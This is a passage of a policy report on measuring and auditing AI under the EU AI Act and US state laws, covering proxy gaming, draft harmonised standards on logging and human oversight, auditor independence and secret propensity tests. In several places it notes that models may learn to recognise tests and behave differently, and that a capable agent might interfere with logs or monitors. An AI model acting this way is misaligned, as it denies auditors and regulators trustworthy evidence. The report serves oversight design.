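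A legal limit on the measured rate gives a developer a reason to keep training the model until it passes, and this training may teach the model to recognise tests. Researchers call the general problem proxy gaming, which means scoring well on a measurable stand-in for a goal without achieving the goal. *Using AI Alignment Theory to understand the potential pitfalls of regulatory frameworks* (Tlaie, 2024) applies the idea to the AI Act by treating the law as if it were an AI system with a badly chosen objective.

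In one of his scenarios, a provider of face recognition for public places has to show that its system is accurate, so it designs the system to process only clear images. Suppose 1,000 people walk past a camera, 600 in good light and 400 in a dark crowd, and the system correctly identifies 99% of the first group and 80% of the second. Its overall accuracy is 91.4%. If it discards the 400 difficult images, its reported accuracy rises to 99%, but the number of people it identifies correctly falls from 914 to 594.

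Tlaie proposes testing systems in poor light and crowded places, reporting their performance in each condition, and holding regular independent audits and surprise inspections. His scenarios are invented, so they illustrate how a company could game the Act but aren't evidence that any company has. He slightly overstates the gap in the law, because the Act requires a high-risk system's data to reflect the setting where people will use it. An authority could cite that requirement to object to tests that use only clear images.

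A company can also end up in this position without trying to cheat. Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, describe systems that improve on a specified measure at the expense of the broader requirement behind it or of the system's main task. They argue that the AI Act rests on two unstated assumptions:

- Every legal requirement has at least one measure that accurately shows whether a system meets it.
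- Changing a system to pass that measure will not make the system worse overall.

The recruitment tool shows how both can fail. It selected 30% of the women and 40% of the men, a ratio of 75%, which broke its provider's 80% promise. The provider can keep the promise by cutting the men's rate to 37%, which raises the ratio to 81% without giving any more women an interview.

Roth and colleagues reviewed 74 research papers from 2018 to mid-2023 that measured an extra requirement such as fairness or robustness. Of these, 62 tried to improve the measure, and 48 examined how this affected other measures. Only one gave a concrete recommendation for using such a measure during development to get a better system overall. The review covers heavily cited papers from a few fields and ends before most work on language models, but it is reasonable evidence that standards bodies had little settled science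 to draw on.

A regulator can look for several signs of gaming:

1. Results cluster just inside the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found this among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013).
2. A model does much better on published tests than on new tests of the same kind.
3. The system refuses or discards more cases than before, or the company excludes more of them from its results.
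4. The required measure improves while related measures get worse.
5. Scores improve, but complaints and incidents in real use do not fall.

Any of these signs would justify an unannounced test or a request for the full results, but none of them proves gaming. For example, results may cluster near a limit because a company stops spending money once it has met the requirement.

### What the European standards would let an inspector check

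In the EU, measures gain legal force mainly through harmonised standards. In 2023 the European Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards for the AI Act, and it amended the request in 2025. The Commission notes that a system that follows a cited standard is presumed to conform, which shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. Roth and colleagues add that people harmed by such a system would find it much harder to establish liability in court. A badly chosen measure could therefore make it harder for both regulators and the people harmed to hold a company responsible.

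According to the European Commission, the request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43, which concern high-risk systems. It does not cover Article 55, so these standards will not specify how the provider of a leading general-purpose model should test it for misalignment.

| Document | What an inspector could check | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | The provider's procedures and whether it follows them | Cited in the Official Journal |
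| prEN 18228, risk management | The provider's criteria for acceptable risk, test plan and risk file | Draft |
| prEN 18229-1, logging | Whether the logs allow someone to reconstruct what the system did | Draft |
| prEN 18229-3, human oversight | Whether a person can override the system and bring it to a safe state | Draft |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200, controllability | Whether a person can observe the system's state and take control | Published in 2024, with no presumption of conformity |

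#### Risk management

The May 2026 draft of prEN 18228, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Under its process, providers identify hazards, test and control risks, and then collect information after the product is on sale. An auditor could check whether the provider fixed its criteria before it saw the test results and whether the remaining risk met them.

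The draft standard contains no number that a court could use to decide that a provider's criteria were too lenient. The Code of Practice has the same weakness, because providers set their own limits. A provider could set a loose limit, meet it, and still gain the presumption of conformity for the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

#### Logging

The standard prEN 18229-1 was originally going to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, shows that the drafters had split the standard into three parts by July 2026. The first part, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, now covers only logging.

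The logging requirements give inspectors more to check than the risk standard does. A system must record events automatically, and its logs must let an authority or the provider verify that it worked like the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An inspector could pick a decision and try to reconstruct it from the logs. If a possible harm is irreversible, the logs must last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. That could be much longer than the Act's six-month minimum, which would help when a loan defaults after two years.

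An "event" can also be an expected change that does not happen, so a provider could log that a reviewer did not respond to a warning. The provider still decides which events to record, based on the hazards it has identified.

#### Human oversight and control

The third part covers oversight. The contents list of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from DIN, Germany's national standards body, includes the time people have to react, situations where they are overloaded, and cases where nobody could intervene in real time. It also lists separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and on moving the system to a safe state. An inspector could test each of these functions by using it.

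One draft clause concerns testing for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier had doubted that standards bodies would demand experiments for every high-risk system, so this clause could matter a good deal if the final text keeps it. Its value will depend on whether providers must test people at their normal workload and on what they must do if the results are bad.

ISO/IEC TS 8200 is an international technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, meaning the ability of a person or another outside agent to intervene in how a system works. It covers how to observe a system's state, transfer control, deal with uncertainty during the transfer and verify that these functions work. An auditor could time a handover or check whether the system reports its state correctly during one. The specification is closer to the off-switch problem than the risk standard is, but it treats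 control as an engineering function, so passing its checks would not show that a capable model has no tendency to get around the controls.

#### Why the standards are late

The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. It also rejected an existing international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, as a way to meet Article 17, because the standard and the Act use different concepts of risk.

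In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to finish the standards by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would complete six of the most delayed drafts. If national members approved a draft at public consultation, CEN and CENELEC would skip the final vote and leave comments for the next edition. This saves time, but a known fault could remain in a standard that already protects companies. As a partial safeguard, the Commission would assess every requested standard before its public consultation, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

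The quality management standard still failed its first vote. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that it drew 1,288 comments and that too few countries voted in favour, representing too small a share of the population. After revision, it became the first AI Act standard cited in the Official Journal, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) noted on 2 December. Complying with it gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17, which concerns a provider's procedures, so an authority cannot infer that a system is accurate or easy to stop.

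The other drafts will probably miss the 2026 target. Germany's consultation on the risk standard ran until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and DIN accepted comments on the oversight standard until 7 October. CEN's catalogue lists the logging standard for publication on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first duties on high-risk systems apply.

Those duties were postponed partly because the standards were late. But Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates apply whether or not the standards have been published. If a standard is late again, providers will have to show compliance without it. The Commission can write "common specifications" as a substitute, but it told the EU's ombudsman that it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance instead.

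#### Who writes them

CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Companies have the most technical staff to send, and campaigners at Corporate Europe Observatory complained that large technology firms dominate the work. The Commission replied that, according to a 2025 survey, more than half of the committee's experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or academia.

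That survey can't settle the dispute, because ETUC reports that only 146 of 195 eligible participants answered. If 75 of those who answered came from outside industry, and all 49 who did not answer worked for companies, only about 38% of eligible participants would be from outside industry. Counting people also ignores how much time each can spend on drafting, and an "independent" consultant may have corporate clients.

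Groups from outside big business hold some influential posts. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a group that tries to widen participation. Consumer and environmental organisations also take part. Seven Commission officials attend as observers and advise on the law, but they do not vote or draft standards.

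Outsiders cannot check the balance of interests on the committee. Its online platform shows which national body appointed an expert, but not who employs the expert, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations. The Commission argues that drafts and minutes are not yet EU law, so the public's right of access to harmonised standards does not extend to them. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing each expert's employer and clients would be a modest step that would let readers see who had an interest in a loose limit.

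#### Repeatable tests and secret tests

Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, tests should be reproducible and leave no room for arbitrary choices. A stop button can be tested this way, since two laboratories can press it and compare results, but a model's propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways, are harder to test. Publishing the test questions means developers can train on them and models can learn to recognise them, while keeping them secret means companies cannot know in advance whether they will pass.

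A standard could publish the method for producing tests but keep the tests secret. It might specify the type of task, the share of tasks that give the AI system a chance to misbehave, and how to count violations. An independent body would write new tasks for each inspection and release them afterwards. Violation rates would differ slightly between sets of tasks, so the standard would also have to state how much difference is acceptable.

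### Auditors

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, which California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not. The value of an audit depends on the standard the auditor applies. If that standard is the company's own framework, and the framework promises only to "consider" evidence of misalignment, the auditor can confirm that the company considered the evidence without learning whether the model is safe. Congress could block state audit requirements like Illinois's by passing the FRONTIER Act.

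Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify developers, who would gain some protection in lawsuits over injuries or damage. That protection would give developers a reason to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report their misconduct. A register helps expose dishonest auditors, but joining it does not prove that an auditor can measure an AI system's propensities.

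#### When the developer pays

An auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The experiment in Gujarat is the best evidence that changing this arrangement helps. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

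A legislature could copy this for AI by requiring developers to pay into a fund that the regulator uses to hire auditors. Random assignment would work less well for AI because there are few qualified evaluators, and many have worked for the companies they would examine. Repeating measurements is also harder with a model that can detect that it is being tested than with a chimney. But a second team could at least check whether the first had counted violations correctly and reported every result.

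#### What auditors can see

Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to do more than send a model requests and read its answers. With only that access, an auditor could give the coding agent new tasks but could not tell whether the developer had trained it on similar tests. Training records would help answer that question. Access to the model's internal workings would let the auditor look for signs that it recognises when it is being tested, and logs of internal use would let the auditor find violations that happened outside tests.

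Developers have fair reasons to limit auditors' access, since an auditor's computer could leak a model's weights or customers' data. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises with its equipment. Limits that keep auditors from answering the question they were given are harder to justify. METR and Redwood Research accepted such limits when they investigated the Hugging Face breach.

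A drafter should therefore require the audit report to list everything the auditor requested and did not receive. The auditor must also be free to report that the evidence supports no conclusion, as Apollo in effect did with Opus 4.6. The law then has to specify what happens after an inconclusive audit, because if it counts as a pass, a developer benefits when its model is hard to test.

### Whether to wait for better measurement

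The case for waiting is that a poor measure can do more harm than none. Once a standard contains a number, companies design their products to meet it, and those that succeed benefit from the presumption of conformity. The EU took more than three years after its first request for standards to cite one, on the relatively familiar subject of quality management, so correcting a bad test of alignment could take just as long. Auditors who certified models using such a test would also reassure the public without good reason.

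Supporters of starting now can answer that waiting alone does not produce better measurements. Developers hold the logs, training records and internal models that researchers need, and they have little reason to share unfavourable results unless a law requires it. Meanwhile, they continue to release models. Regulators also need practice before a crisis, because an agency that has never inspected a developer will not know what to ask for.

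The argument for waiting is convincing only for rules that set a pass mark on tests of a model's propensities, or how it tends to behave. Inspectors can already check whether a stop command works, whether logs are complete, whether a monitor catches planted violations and whether a company set its limits before testing. A model's ability to recognise tests affects these checks much less, although a capable agent might still interfere with a log or monitor. A law could require these checks now and make developers report propensity results in full, without giving legal protection to companies that score well.

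The law should also state how good a propensity test must be before models are required to pass it. For example, tests before release might have to predict the violation rate in real use to within a factor of two for several models in a row. Checking those predictions would require developers to keep reliable logs after release.
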